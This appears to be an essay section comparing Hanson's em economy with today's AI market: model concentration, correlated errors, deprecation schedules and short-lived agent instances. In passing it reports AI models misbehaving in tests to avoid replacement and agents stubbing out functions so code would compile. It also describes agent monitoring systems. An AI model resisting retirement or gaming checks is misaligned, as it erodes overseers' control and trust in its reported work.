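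Hanson expects programmers to run fast so that one mind can coordinate more of the work. This fits how heavily providers promote their fast services for coding, but Anthropic recommends speed mainly when a human programmer is waiting. Price lists don't show whether customers also pay for speed in agents that manage others. Customers have a good reason to do so when many agents depend on one coordinator. If the coordinator uses 5 percent of the tokens, running it in fast mode adds 5 percent to the total bill but shortens every other agent's wait for instructions.

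## Market data on how few base models supply AI labor

A coordinating agent and all the agents it directs can run on a single base model. Hanson expects emulated workers to be almost as uniform. In *The Age of Em*, most wages go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each known by a single name, such as "John". These clans know one another very well and discriminate against less common clans. In 1994, Hanson thought the number might be even smaller, with billions of copies of "the first few dozen uploads" filling almost every kind of job.

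### Why a few lineages could win

In Hanson's story of the contract lawyer, copies of the lawyer who accepts the lowest pay take over the market. A slight advantage in quality can have the same effect. A talented human lawyer can work only so many hours, so most clients have to hire someone else, but copies of her could serve them all.

Hanson also expected the first uploads to keep an advantage over later ones, because they would have more experience and lower costs, and employers would already know how well they worked. The advantage would be strong if scanning a new brain cost far more than copying an existing upload. He thought large numbers of standardized workers might also build a reputation more easily, presumably because a client who had hired one copy would know what to expect from the next. In creative trades, however, a large family of copies might lose out because its members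 thought too much alike.

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a gig-work platform on which one agent can do several jobs at once. In the basic version, the platform gives each bid a score of

reputation^0.6 × (budget/price)^0.4

and then adds some random noise. An agent whose reputation is 10 percent below the leader's must therefore charge about 15 percent less to get the same score. A busy human worker turns clients away, and rivals can use those jobs to build their own reputations. An agent that can take every job leaves them fewer chances. When all jobs were of one type, a single agent could dominate the market.

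This effect was weaker when the work was more varied, because the platform tracked reputation separately for each type of job and agents could specialize. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents get equal shares and close to 1 when one agent gets everything, fell from 0.70 with one type of job to 0.24 with 64. The 100 agents in these runs acted at random, so the figures illustrate a mechanism and don't predict shares in a real market. Still, they suggest there may be fewer leading base models than clans, because one language model can do both translation and programming. An em needs years of practice to master a trade, so different clans could lead in law and in engineering.

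### Shares of AI use

Some of the broadest independent data on AI use come from the OpenRouter marketplace. Demirer and colleagues counted 651 models from 85 developers that had appeared there by December 2025. Ten models handled about 60 percent of the tokens, and none of the ten had existed in February. Google and Anthropic together handled more than half of all tokens until September. Anthropic's share peaked at 50 percent early in the year, Google's at just over 40 percent around midyear, and DeepSeek's at 20 percent. Meta, Mistral and Qwen each held between 1 and 10 percent.

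The economists warn that these shares don't represent the global market. OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers, many at young companies, and programming makes up nearly half of recent use. The data exclude chatbot subscriptions and businesses' direct purchases from model developers. Azure's shares are even less informative about customers' preferences, because OpenAI's models were the only widely used models sold there during the period.

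Token counts are also an awkward way to test a prediction about wages. Paid ems would earn similar wages, so a clan's share of wages should be close to its share of paid work. AI prices vary much more, by a factor of up to 100 among models with similar benchmark results. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, finds that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are expensive and heavily used, while open-weight models are cheap and also used in large volumes.

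*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) measures concentration on OpenRouter in dollars. The usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of sellers' percentage shares. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same index. For developers, the index rose from 1,996 to 3,436, equivalent to a drop from five equal-sized developers to about three.

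*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports the opposite trend. Its concentration index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, equivalent to a change from about two equal competitors to about five. The paper combines OpenRouter listings, Epoch AI's records of models and 62 milestones, so its data may not reflect what customers spent. The periods covered may also explain the difference in trend, since OpenAI had few strong rivals at first. Both indexes end at the equivalent of three to five equal competitors.

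How these figures compare with Hanson's depends on what counts as a clan.

| Possible counterpart of a clan | Number on OpenRouter | Why the number may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Any model ever listed | 651 | Includes retired models and modified versions of others |
| Developer | 85 | Some developers only modify other companies' models |
| Developer of closed models | 10 | Leaves out open-weight models |
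| Model in the top ten, with about 60 percent of tokens | 10 | Several can come from one developer |
| Equal-sized developer, by dollars | About 3 | Leaves out sales outside OpenRouter |

Even the longest of these lists has fewer entries than Hanson's 1,000 clans, and the counts based on use are below his few dozen uploads. But his 1,000 clans supply most of the labor in an entire economy, and AI agents are far from doing that. The number of important base models could grow if agents spread to work that today's models do badly.

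A base model and its variants come closest to a clan, because they all descend from one original. The variants form sub-lineages, much like copies of one em who learned different trades. By this definition, there are fewer clans than listed models, but outsiders can't always tell which models share an origin.

### Training costs, open weights and distillation

AI easily meets Hanson's condition that a new mind should cost far more than a copy, because training a leading model takes data, expertise and a lot of compute. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of developers selling closed models on OpenRouter stayed at 10 from April to December 2025, while the total number of developers kept growing. Access to chips is another barrier, since a few technology companies own most of the world's AI compute.

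Customers add to the concentration by settling on one model. On Azure, at least half of firms used only one model in any given month, and most of those that used several still gave one of them over 90 percent of their business. On OpenRouter, only 35.8 percent of applications used two or more models in the latest month that *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* covers. But different customers settle on different models. No model led in every category of work that Demirer and colleagues tracked, and Google's models led in just over half.

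Open-weight models work against concentration by making it cheaper to enter the market. Their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell to 25 percent by December. However, the study that reports these figures elsewhere describes the share as consistently below 30 percent.

More sellers don't necessarily mean more lineages. In late 2025, 14 open-weight models had at least ten hosts each. All the hosts of a model run the same weights, so their agents share the same weaknesses. A company that trains those weights further and sells the result under its own name adds a variant to an existing lineage, and its customers may not know where the model came from.

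Distillation lets a developer copy much of a model's behavior without having its weights. The developer sends the original model many prompts, collects the answers and trains another model, usually a smaller one, to give similar answers. The new model belongs to a different company, but its behavior comes partly from the original. It may lack some of the original's skills and have others learned from different data. Hanson worried that pirates who stole one copy of an upload could put millions of copies to work. A company that distills a rival's model gets only an imperfect imitation, but it can make one from answers the rival already sells, without stealing the model itself. Distillation can therefore increase the number of competitors while making their models more alike.

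### Shared mistakes

Using models from several developers protects customers better if the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. One covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same developer shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers.

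Random choice is a low standard for comparison, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. Such temptation doesn't as easily explain why Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two. If the models share an origin, a customer who used both to guard against errors would have gained almost nothing.

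Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model. If 20 employers ranked applicants independently, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would be 0.75^20, or about 0.3 percent. When the employers used a random mix of language models, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview, though some of them may have been poor candidates. But in a version where each employer could hire only one person, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all employers used the same model, because the favored applicants had more offers to choose from.

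Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a simple formula for the danger of shared errors. Suppose a fraction π of questions defeats every model, and on the rest each model fails independently with probability a. The chance that all m models fail on the same question is

π + (1 − π) · a^m

Suppose each model is wrong 10 percent of the time and half of these errors are shared. Then π is 5 percent and a is about 5.3 percent.

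| Number of models | All wrong, if errors are independent | All wrong, if half of errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.0% |

With shared errors, adding models beyond the second brings almost no further protection.

Sharing an agent doesn't change the average number of failures, but it makes them happen together. If 100 companies use agents that each have an independent 1 percent chance of a serious failure every year, about one company a year has to recover from a failure. If they all use the same agent and it fails everywhere or nowhere, there is a 1 percent chance each year that it fails at all 100 companies at once, and then none can take over another's work.

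Chen looked for such shared failures among 67 models from 21 providers. All of them missed the same 17 of 330 math problems, or 5.2 percent. In a smaller test, 18 models all failed on the same 5 of 63 difficult programming problems. On a multiple-choice science test, Chen found no question that every model missed, but when Chen removed the answer options from 79 of the questions, all the models failed on 10 of them. These counts are small, and a mistake in an answer key would also make every model look wrong.

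Using different models still helps somewhat. Chen found that errors had a correlation of 0.80 across repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. Combining answers from three different models was, on average, 2.7 percentage points more accurate than combining three answers from the best model.

Adding weaker models can cancel out this gain. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of them, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option in 87 percent of cases, so they often outvoted the correct ones.

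### Similar answers to open questions

Different models may also produce similar answers in work that has no single right answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests drawn from real conversations, using settings that encourage variety. It measured similarity with software that turns the meaning of a text into a list of numbers, on a scale where 1 means the same. For a single model, the average similarity of answers to one request was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used some identical phrases when asked to advertise phone cases.

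Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request will always resemble one another to some extent. They found that 20 to 32 percent of answer pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so part of the similarity remains unexplained. Neither team collected answers from people for comparison, but Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that did. It found that models' answers to creative tasks were much more alike than people's.

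The two teams also disagree about how to describe models' answers to a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues report two main groups, which compare time to a river or a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried a similar request on 15 other models, 80.5 percent of the answers mentioned a river, only 13.6 percent mentioned a weaver, and there were many rarer comparisons. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and they could increase variety by changing the prompt. Hanson thought that an upload in a family of a million copies would try especially hard to be different. Language models don't seem to do this unprompted, but users can ask them to.

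Hanson's point about creative trades may apply even more strongly to AI. Two clans will differ as much as two people do, so an employer who tires of one clan's ideas can hire from another. But switching to another developer's model may bring much the same ideas again.

### Who decides for the copies

According to Hanson, ems trust their clans more than people today trust their families. Clans raise money, accept legal liability and negotiate over work for their members, and try to keep them from competing with one another. Where ems can legally own themselves, a leading clan could use its large market share to bargain for better pay for its members.

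Copies of a base model belong to a company or run on its hardware, and they have no such bargaining power, whether or not they cooperate. The developer of a closed model bargains for itself, and nobody bargains for a lineage whose weights are open. A large market share therefore strengthens the developer. The developer has less reason than a clan to protect any particular lineage, because it can replace its leading model with a new one and keep its customers, while a clan that loses its customers loses its income.

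## Release records on how quickly models replace one another

In Hanson's scenario, people can tweak an emulated brain but can't usefully reorganize it, so an em clan rarely has to compete with a better-designed mind. Developers of language models, however, release new designs every few months. Many of Hanson's predictions, including pay close to the cost of hardware, describe where an economy settles once its workers stop changing. An economy of AI agents may never reach that point if the agents keep changing.

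### Careers and retirement in the em economy

Hanson expects most working ems to have a subjective age (the years they have experienced) of 50 or more, near the age when productivity peaks in their jobs. Experience keeps making them more productive for decades, but a brain that has adapted to one environment gradually becomes inflexible. Within a few subjective centuries, ems can no longer compete with younger ones and have to retire. The younger ems are no better designed, and some may even be earlier copies of the same person.

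Retirement costs little because a retired emulation that slows to a thousandth of human speed needs about a thousandth of the hardware. Retirees live on at the margins, rather like ghosts. The main threat to them is instability in the civilization that runs their hardware.

These careers are short in calendar time. An em running at 1,000 times human speed lives through a century in about five weeks and three centuries in about 16. The economy Hanson describes doubles in less than a month, so much changes during a career, but the workers at the end have the same kind of mind as those at the beginning.

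### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 overtook it. Epoch dates the release of Claude Opus 3 to February 29, 2024, although Anthropic dates it to March. Claude Opus 3 was the first of 17 new leaders through June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and none led for as long as 100 days.

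| Model | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 58 |

Epoch counts any increase in the score as a change of leader, so some of these changes were tiny. GPT-5 lost first place to GPT-5 Pro by half a point, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Epoch says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. Many leaders also lost to a model from their own developer. Going by release dates, these include o1-mini, o3-pro and GPT-5, which all lost to other OpenAI models.

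It isn't clear which model led in June 2026. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160, while Epoch's table shows GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. The lead has probably changed again since then. Globaia, an undated dashboard that uses Epoch's data, lists a highest score of 174 and counts 12 times that the record passed from one developer to another. Epoch refits the index from time to time, so scores from different dates aren't exactly comparable, but a refit is unlikely to explain the whole 13-point rise from 161.

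### From launch to withdrawal

Models stay in service long after they lose the lead. The table below combines release dates from Epoch and Google Cloud with withdrawal dates from Google Cloud, OpenAI's *Deprecations* and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The release date for Claude Opus 3 comes from Anthropic. The table covers access through an API, the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. The last few withdrawal dates are in the future. GPT-4o's time in service is measured from the release of its first version to the withdrawal of its last ones.

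| Model | Release | End of API service | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | March 2026 | 36 |
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | January 2027 | 32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, first version | May 2024 | May 2025 | 12 |
| o1 | December 2024 | October 2026 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
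| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |

Service lives seem to be getting shorter, but the table exaggerates this because it includes a model released in late 2025 only if the developer has already set a withdrawal date. Anthropic has set no withdrawal date for most of its current models. It promises only not to retire them before a certain date, generally a year after release.

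Chat products drop models sooner than APIs do. OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT after four months, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, but will keep it in the API until April 2027. GPT-5 led Epoch's index for two months and stayed in ChatGPT for six, and it will be available in the API for 16 months in total.

Customers who switch to the model a developer recommends may soon have to switch again. When OpenAI shut down the first version of GPT-4 in March 2026, it recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 as replacements. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5 less than nine months later and GPT-4.1 the month after that. In August the company recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the successor to GPT-5, but by November, while GPT-5 was still available, it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol instead.

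When OpenAI shuts down a model, the variants that customers have trained from it shut down the same day. Hanson expects something similar in trades that employ ems in large numbers, where whole teams start work together and retire together. But em teams retire because their members have aged. A model's weights don't degrade, so it falls behind only because its successors are better and the world has changed since its training.

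### Workers who keep improving

Because of this turnover, an hour of chip time runs a better worker each year. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model from March 2026, scores about four points higher on Epoch's index than o1, OpenAI's leading model 15 months earlier. OpenAI now recommends GPT-6 Luna to replace both GPT-4o, its former flagship, and GPT-5 nano, one of its smallest models.

Ems' abilities would be closer to fixed than those of AI agents, so a human who could compete with ems at one hardware price could expect to remain competitive until that price changed. Someone competing with AI agents can lose her job to a newer model even if chip rents stay the same. Employers also have less time to learn a model's habits. In the earlier Price equation example, selection stopped once every worker was a copy of the same person, but each new base model introduces new differences, so selection can resume.

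Developers have to recover their training costs quickly. If training costs $1 billion, a developer must earn $250 million a month above its serving costs to recover that in four months, or about $63 million a month to recover it in 16. An em clan could spread the cost of one education over a century of work by every copy that received it.

Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* estimates that OpenAI probably did not recover the cost of developing GPT-5. It puts the model's lifetime at four months, roughly the time until OpenAI released GPT-5.2. With an estimated gross margin of about 30 percent, the model's gross profit over those months was less than OpenAI had spent on research and development in the four months before launch. The comparison is rough because some of that spending went to other models and some work on GPT-5 happened earlier. Epoch's article, as reposted in *Inside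 OpenAI's unit economics* (2026), compares leading models to rapidly depreciating infrastructure.

A model that is soon replaced can still make money. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its serving costs by $13.9 billion, about twice what it spent on all its other compute. However, *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* points out that open models could shorten the time developers have to earn such returns. If open models match a $10 billion model within six months, customers may stop paying extra for it before it has earned back its cost.

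### When it pays to switch a model off

Suppose a provider rents each chip for $4 an hour. In an hour, an old model can complete 10 tasks, and customers pay $1 for each. Its successor needs more compute and completes only 8, but customers pay $2 for each because the work is better.

| Per chip-hour | Old model, chips full | Old model, chips half full | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10 | 5 | 8 |
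| Revenue | $10 | $5 | $16 |
| Rent | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| Surplus | $6 | $1 | $12 |

If the provider can't get more chips and customers are waiting for the successor, each hour spent running the old model costs it at least $6 in lost surplus. The provider should then switch the old model off, even though it makes money. Anthropic similarly says that it retires models to free up capacity for new releases.

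When chips are plentiful, the provider can run both models, and the old one is worth keeping if most of its customers would leave rather than switch to the successor. Each task that moves to the successor brings in $2 and uses 50 cents of chip time. With half-full chips, the provider gains from retiring the old model if more than about 13 percent of its tasks move. With full chips, more than 40 percent have to move.

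Chips serving an old model are often underused because its requests can't share a batch with its successor's. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) states that the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in line with their number. Commenters on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a LessWrong post, doubted this. They argued that most of the cost should depend on how many people use the models, and noted that OpenAI offers about 100 of them. Both views are partly right. When customers switch models, the chip time for their tasks moves with them, but every extra model also needs a minimum set of chips and engineers to maintain it.

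### GPT-4o's return and other delays

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, a model known for its people-pleasing style. Users protested so strongly that the company brought it back for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found signs of personal attachment, such as companionship, in 27 percent of 1,482 posts from the protest. Other users had spent a lot of time learning the model's quirks and building their work around it. In *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), one Japanese user compares the old model to a friend and describes crying all morning, while an English-speaking user complains only that the new one reasons poorly. People who post in protest are not typical users, so these studies can't show how common such feelings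 were.

OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company used their feedback to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026. By then, 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. If that figure includes people on free accounts, who may not have been able to choose GPT-4o, it understates the model's popularity among those who could. It also doesn't measure how many users would have stayed with GPT-4o if it had remained the default. On OpenRouter, where customers can choose freely, the ten leading models in late 2025 had all appeared since February of that year, so most customers there seem willing to switch.

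The protest delayed GPT-4o's retirement by six months. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional closeness can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. Such a trait could help a model stay in service even if nobody designed it for that purpose. Still, OpenAI could satisfy some of these users by giving successor models a similar manner, and the trait would then continue after the original model was retired.

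Businesses resist for more practical reasons. In *Clarification on Stable Replacement Models for gemini-2.5-flash and gemini-2.5-pro*, a company with both models in production asked Google what would replace them in June 2026, since the newer models were still previews. Google later moved the date to October at the earliest. When OpenAI withdrew the preview of GPT-4.5 in 2025, VentureBeat's *OpenAI moves forward with GPT-4.5 deprecation in API* described anguish among developers who had less than a month to switch models.

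Developers ease such changes by giving advance notice. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for its main models, though previews may get only two weeks. Anthropic gives at least 60 days. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* offers organizations some older models for a limited time while they adapt. Some customers can also arrange dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, which makes sense for the developer if they pay at least as much as it could earn by using the chips for something else.

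Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once others have downloaded it, but hosts can stop serving it. The data company Snowflake announced in *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* that it would drop OpenAI's two open-weight models less than nine months after their release. A customer who depends on one of them can rent chips and run it, so the model can stay in use as long as someone will pay to run it.

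### Preserved weights and interviews

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released, and of those it used heavily internally, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retirement and record any preferences they express about future models, though it did not commit to acting on them. Its reasons include the interests of users and researchers, the possibility that models have morally relevant experiences, and safety, since some Claude models had misbehaved in fictional tests to avoid replacement when they had no other way to object.

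In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement and requested a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic acted on both requests. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes further steps for that model. Anthropic kept it available after retirement to paying users of its chat product, and to API customers on request. It also gave Opus 3 a newsletter for weekly essays, after the model expressed interest in sharing its reflections. Anthropic cautions that context can bias a model's answers in such interviews, and it doesn't promise the same treatment to other models.

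Continued access to Opus 3 resembles em retirement more closely than storing a model's weights does, because a retired em keeps thinking, though slowly, and stored weights don't run. Stored weights are more like the archive copies that Hanson thinks ems could afford to save of themselves every five subjective minutes.

Language models have no equally cheap way to keep running. Storing a model with 250 billion two-byte weights would cost about $120 a year at 2 cents per gigabyte a month. Keeping it ready to answer on eight H100 chips, at the list rent of $3.99 per chip per hour, would cost about $280,000 a year, even if hardly anyone used it. A LessWrong commenter suggested restarting old models from time to time instead. Running this one for one day a month would cost about $9,000 a year in rent, and someone would have to maintain the old software.

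A retired em would also remember its career. Opus 3's weights held no memory of its conversations with users, so during the interview Anthropic had to tell the model about its deployment. An em with savings could pay for its own slow retirement, while Opus 3 depends on Anthropic's willingness to keep paying.

### What would bring a steady state

Replacement would slow if new models stopped being much better than old ones. Developers could then recover training costs over many years, and open-weight models would have time to catch up, which would push prices towards the cost of compute. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a halt in progress might leave companies with a one-time loss on what they had spent, after which "the business returns to whatever scale it was at" (quoted in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*).

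Even if models stopped getting more capable, providers would keep replacing them as long as new ones were cheaper to run. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut prices by a factor of about 3 a year. A successor that did the same work with a third of the compute would complete 30 tasks per chip-hour instead of 10, which would give the provider good reason to switch. A steady state therefore requires efficiency to level off too, or training to become so expensive that a small improvement wouldn't recover the cost.

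Neither condition seems close to being met. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its index has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year.

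## Deployed systems that start and discard many instances

A base model usually stays in service for a year or more, but an instance of it may last only a few minutes. Hanson expected many emulated workers to be similarly short-lived. Spurs, the short-task copies that do most of the work in his scenario, start with the workday and end or retire when it is over.

### What spurs save and lose

Hanson expects many spur tasks to take about a subjective hour, and estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. Skipping rest could account for a saving of that size, because a spur copied from a rested original needs hardware only while it works. An em who works 12 hours a day, five days a week, occupies hardware for 168 hours a week to do 60 hours of work, or 2.8 hours for each hour worked.

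The disadvantage of a spur is that whatever it learns is lost when it ends. A commenter at Econlib asked why anyone would keep an emulated chef running after it had come up with a recipe. Hanson replied that in many jobs, workers learn useful things about customers, tools and suppliers. Spurs therefore suit tasks in which a worker learns little that would be useful later.

Forgetting can also keep information private. A police spur could search private records, report only the crimes it found, and then end. Hanson also imagines an em who can't reveal what she knows but wants a colleague to trust her judgment. Each of them puts a spur into a sealed "safe", where the two spurs can talk freely. Only a yes or no comes out, which tells the colleague whether he would agree if he had the same information.

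Hanson expects ems to see a spur as a part of themselves that "they choose not to remember", and not to think of its end as death. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, quotes his remark that "when life is cheap, death can be cheap as well". The reviewer doubts that spurs would accept this, since each would be a fully aware emulation of a person. But he grants that a spur with only enough computing time for its task would have little chance to save itself.

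### Helpers and forks

Many agent products also create short-lived workers. A lead agent divides a job into parts and starts a helper for each one, with its own context. A helper may fill its context by reading dozens of files and trying several approaches that fail. It then returns a short summary, which is added to the lead's context, and the product discards or stores the rest.

A fresh helper gets only its instructions and the background that the lead provides. A fork starts with a copy of the lead's whole context, so it is more like a spur. The provider can cache the shared context and reuse it for every fork. At the prices in the earlier software repair example ($3 per million new input tokens and $0.30 per million cached), reading a 200,000-token context costs $0.60 the first time and $0.06 each time from the cache.

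That 6-cent charge applies again at every step. Suppose the lead has 200,000 tokens of context and needs to find the cause of a bug, a task that takes 40 steps and adds 40,000 tokens. It can do this itself, use a fork, or use a fresh helper that needs 10,000 tokens of background. With either kind of helper, the lead writes 1,000 tokens of instructions and gets back a 1,000-token summary. The lead then works for another 50 steps.

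| Who looks for the bug | Reading the background | Writing instructions and summary | Rereading the results over 50 more steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lead | $2.40 | $0 | $0.60 | $3.00 |
| A fork | $2.40 | $0.03 | $0.03 | $2.46 |
| A fresh helper | $0.15 | $0.03 | $0.03 | $0.21 |

The search costs about another 50 cents in each case, if a quarter of the 40,000 tokens are output. A fresh helper therefore cuts the total cost from about $3.50 to 70 cents, a larger saving than Hanson expected from spurs. A fork saves much less, though several forks can work at the same time.

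Fresh helpers lose this advantage when they need too much background. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much as new ones and a job takes n steps, background costs less for a fresh helper than for a fork only if the helper needs less than this share of the lead's context:

n/(n + 9)

The limit is 82 percent for a 40-step job and 10 percent for a one-step question. Forks are therefore better for quick questions that depend on a long history, and fresh helpers are better for long, self-contained jobs.

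### Sixty-four instances rewrite a program

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner 2026) describes a large project of this kind in detail. Sumner created Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. He wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. He did this in 11 days in May 2026, using about 50 automated workflows and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

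Sumner first spent three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, and saved the results as a guide. A group of instances then went through the program and recorded in a second file how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Every later instance could get the same background from these two files, without inheriting a long conversation. Sumner tested the method on three files before using it on all 1,448.

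For each file, one instance wrote the new code, two looked for faults and one made corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner separated the roles because he believed that a writer, human or AI, is biased towards getting its own work accepted. One reviewer caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice. At the peak, about 64 instances ran at once. If each file got four new instances, the first draft alone used nearly 5,800.

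About two minutes into the full run, some instances disrupted each other's work by using commands that set aside or erased unfinished changes in a folder they all shared. Sumner banned the commands and divided the instances among four separate copies of the project. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, instances replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Both flaws in the instructions and corrections to them can affect every new instance.

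Bun's existing tests all passed before Sumner adopted the new version, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any of them. The rewrite still introduced 19 known bugs, all of which have since been fixed. Most occurred where code looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

The project used 5.9 billion new input tokens, 72 billion cached ones and 690 million output tokens, which would cost about $165,000 at list prices. If 64 instances had run around the clock, that would be about $10 per instance-hour. Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year. At $75 an hour, the rate in the earlier repair example, their time would cost about $450,000. But he says his team would never have spent a year on this, so the agents didn't take work from anyone.

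Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and his estimate of the human effort is a personal judgment. Outsiders can check some of his other claims. Willison (2026) examined his own installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and found a Bun version number newer than any official release. This supports Sumner's statement that Anthropic was already using the Rust version.

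### Thirty thousand agents in one company

Anthropic's staff use agents on a much larger scale. According to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026), about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. A monitoring system screens every action before an agent can carry it out. It examined more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000.

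Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) describes a second system that examines transcripts afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reach a human. This monitoring limits how much an employer can discard, because an agent's transcript must be kept after the agent ends if it is to be reviewed. A police spur, by contrast, protects privacy because what it saw is deleted when it ends.

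These figures also allow a rough estimate of how long the agents last. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that the second system flags one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If they all came from the main platform and each covered one session, the average session lasted three to six minutes. That would be 50 to 100 subjective minutes at 16 times human speed, the earlier estimate based on speech, and close to Hanson's hour. But an agent on this platform made a decision only about every 80 seconds, so such a session would contain two to five decisions. Some transcripts probably cover only part of a session, in which case the agents last longer.

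The number of agents is a poor measure of how much they accomplish. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which measures AI capabilities, calculates that coding agents at least doubled a researcher's effective output at Anthropic. He assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

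Other developers seem to work similarly. OpenAI reports that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once. Such reports are good evidence that companies find it worthwhile to run many instances, since the chips could do other work. They are weaker evidence of how productive the instances are, because developers choose which results to publish and have products to sell. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) says the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor figures like these from inside the company.

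### Many agents against one

In an April 2026 demonstration, nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an AI safety problem and shared their findings in a forum. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that they closed 97 percent of a performance gap, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute. If the researchers each worked 40 hours, the agents worked ten times as many hours in total. The comparison also doesn't show whether nine agents did better than one would have done in 800 hours.

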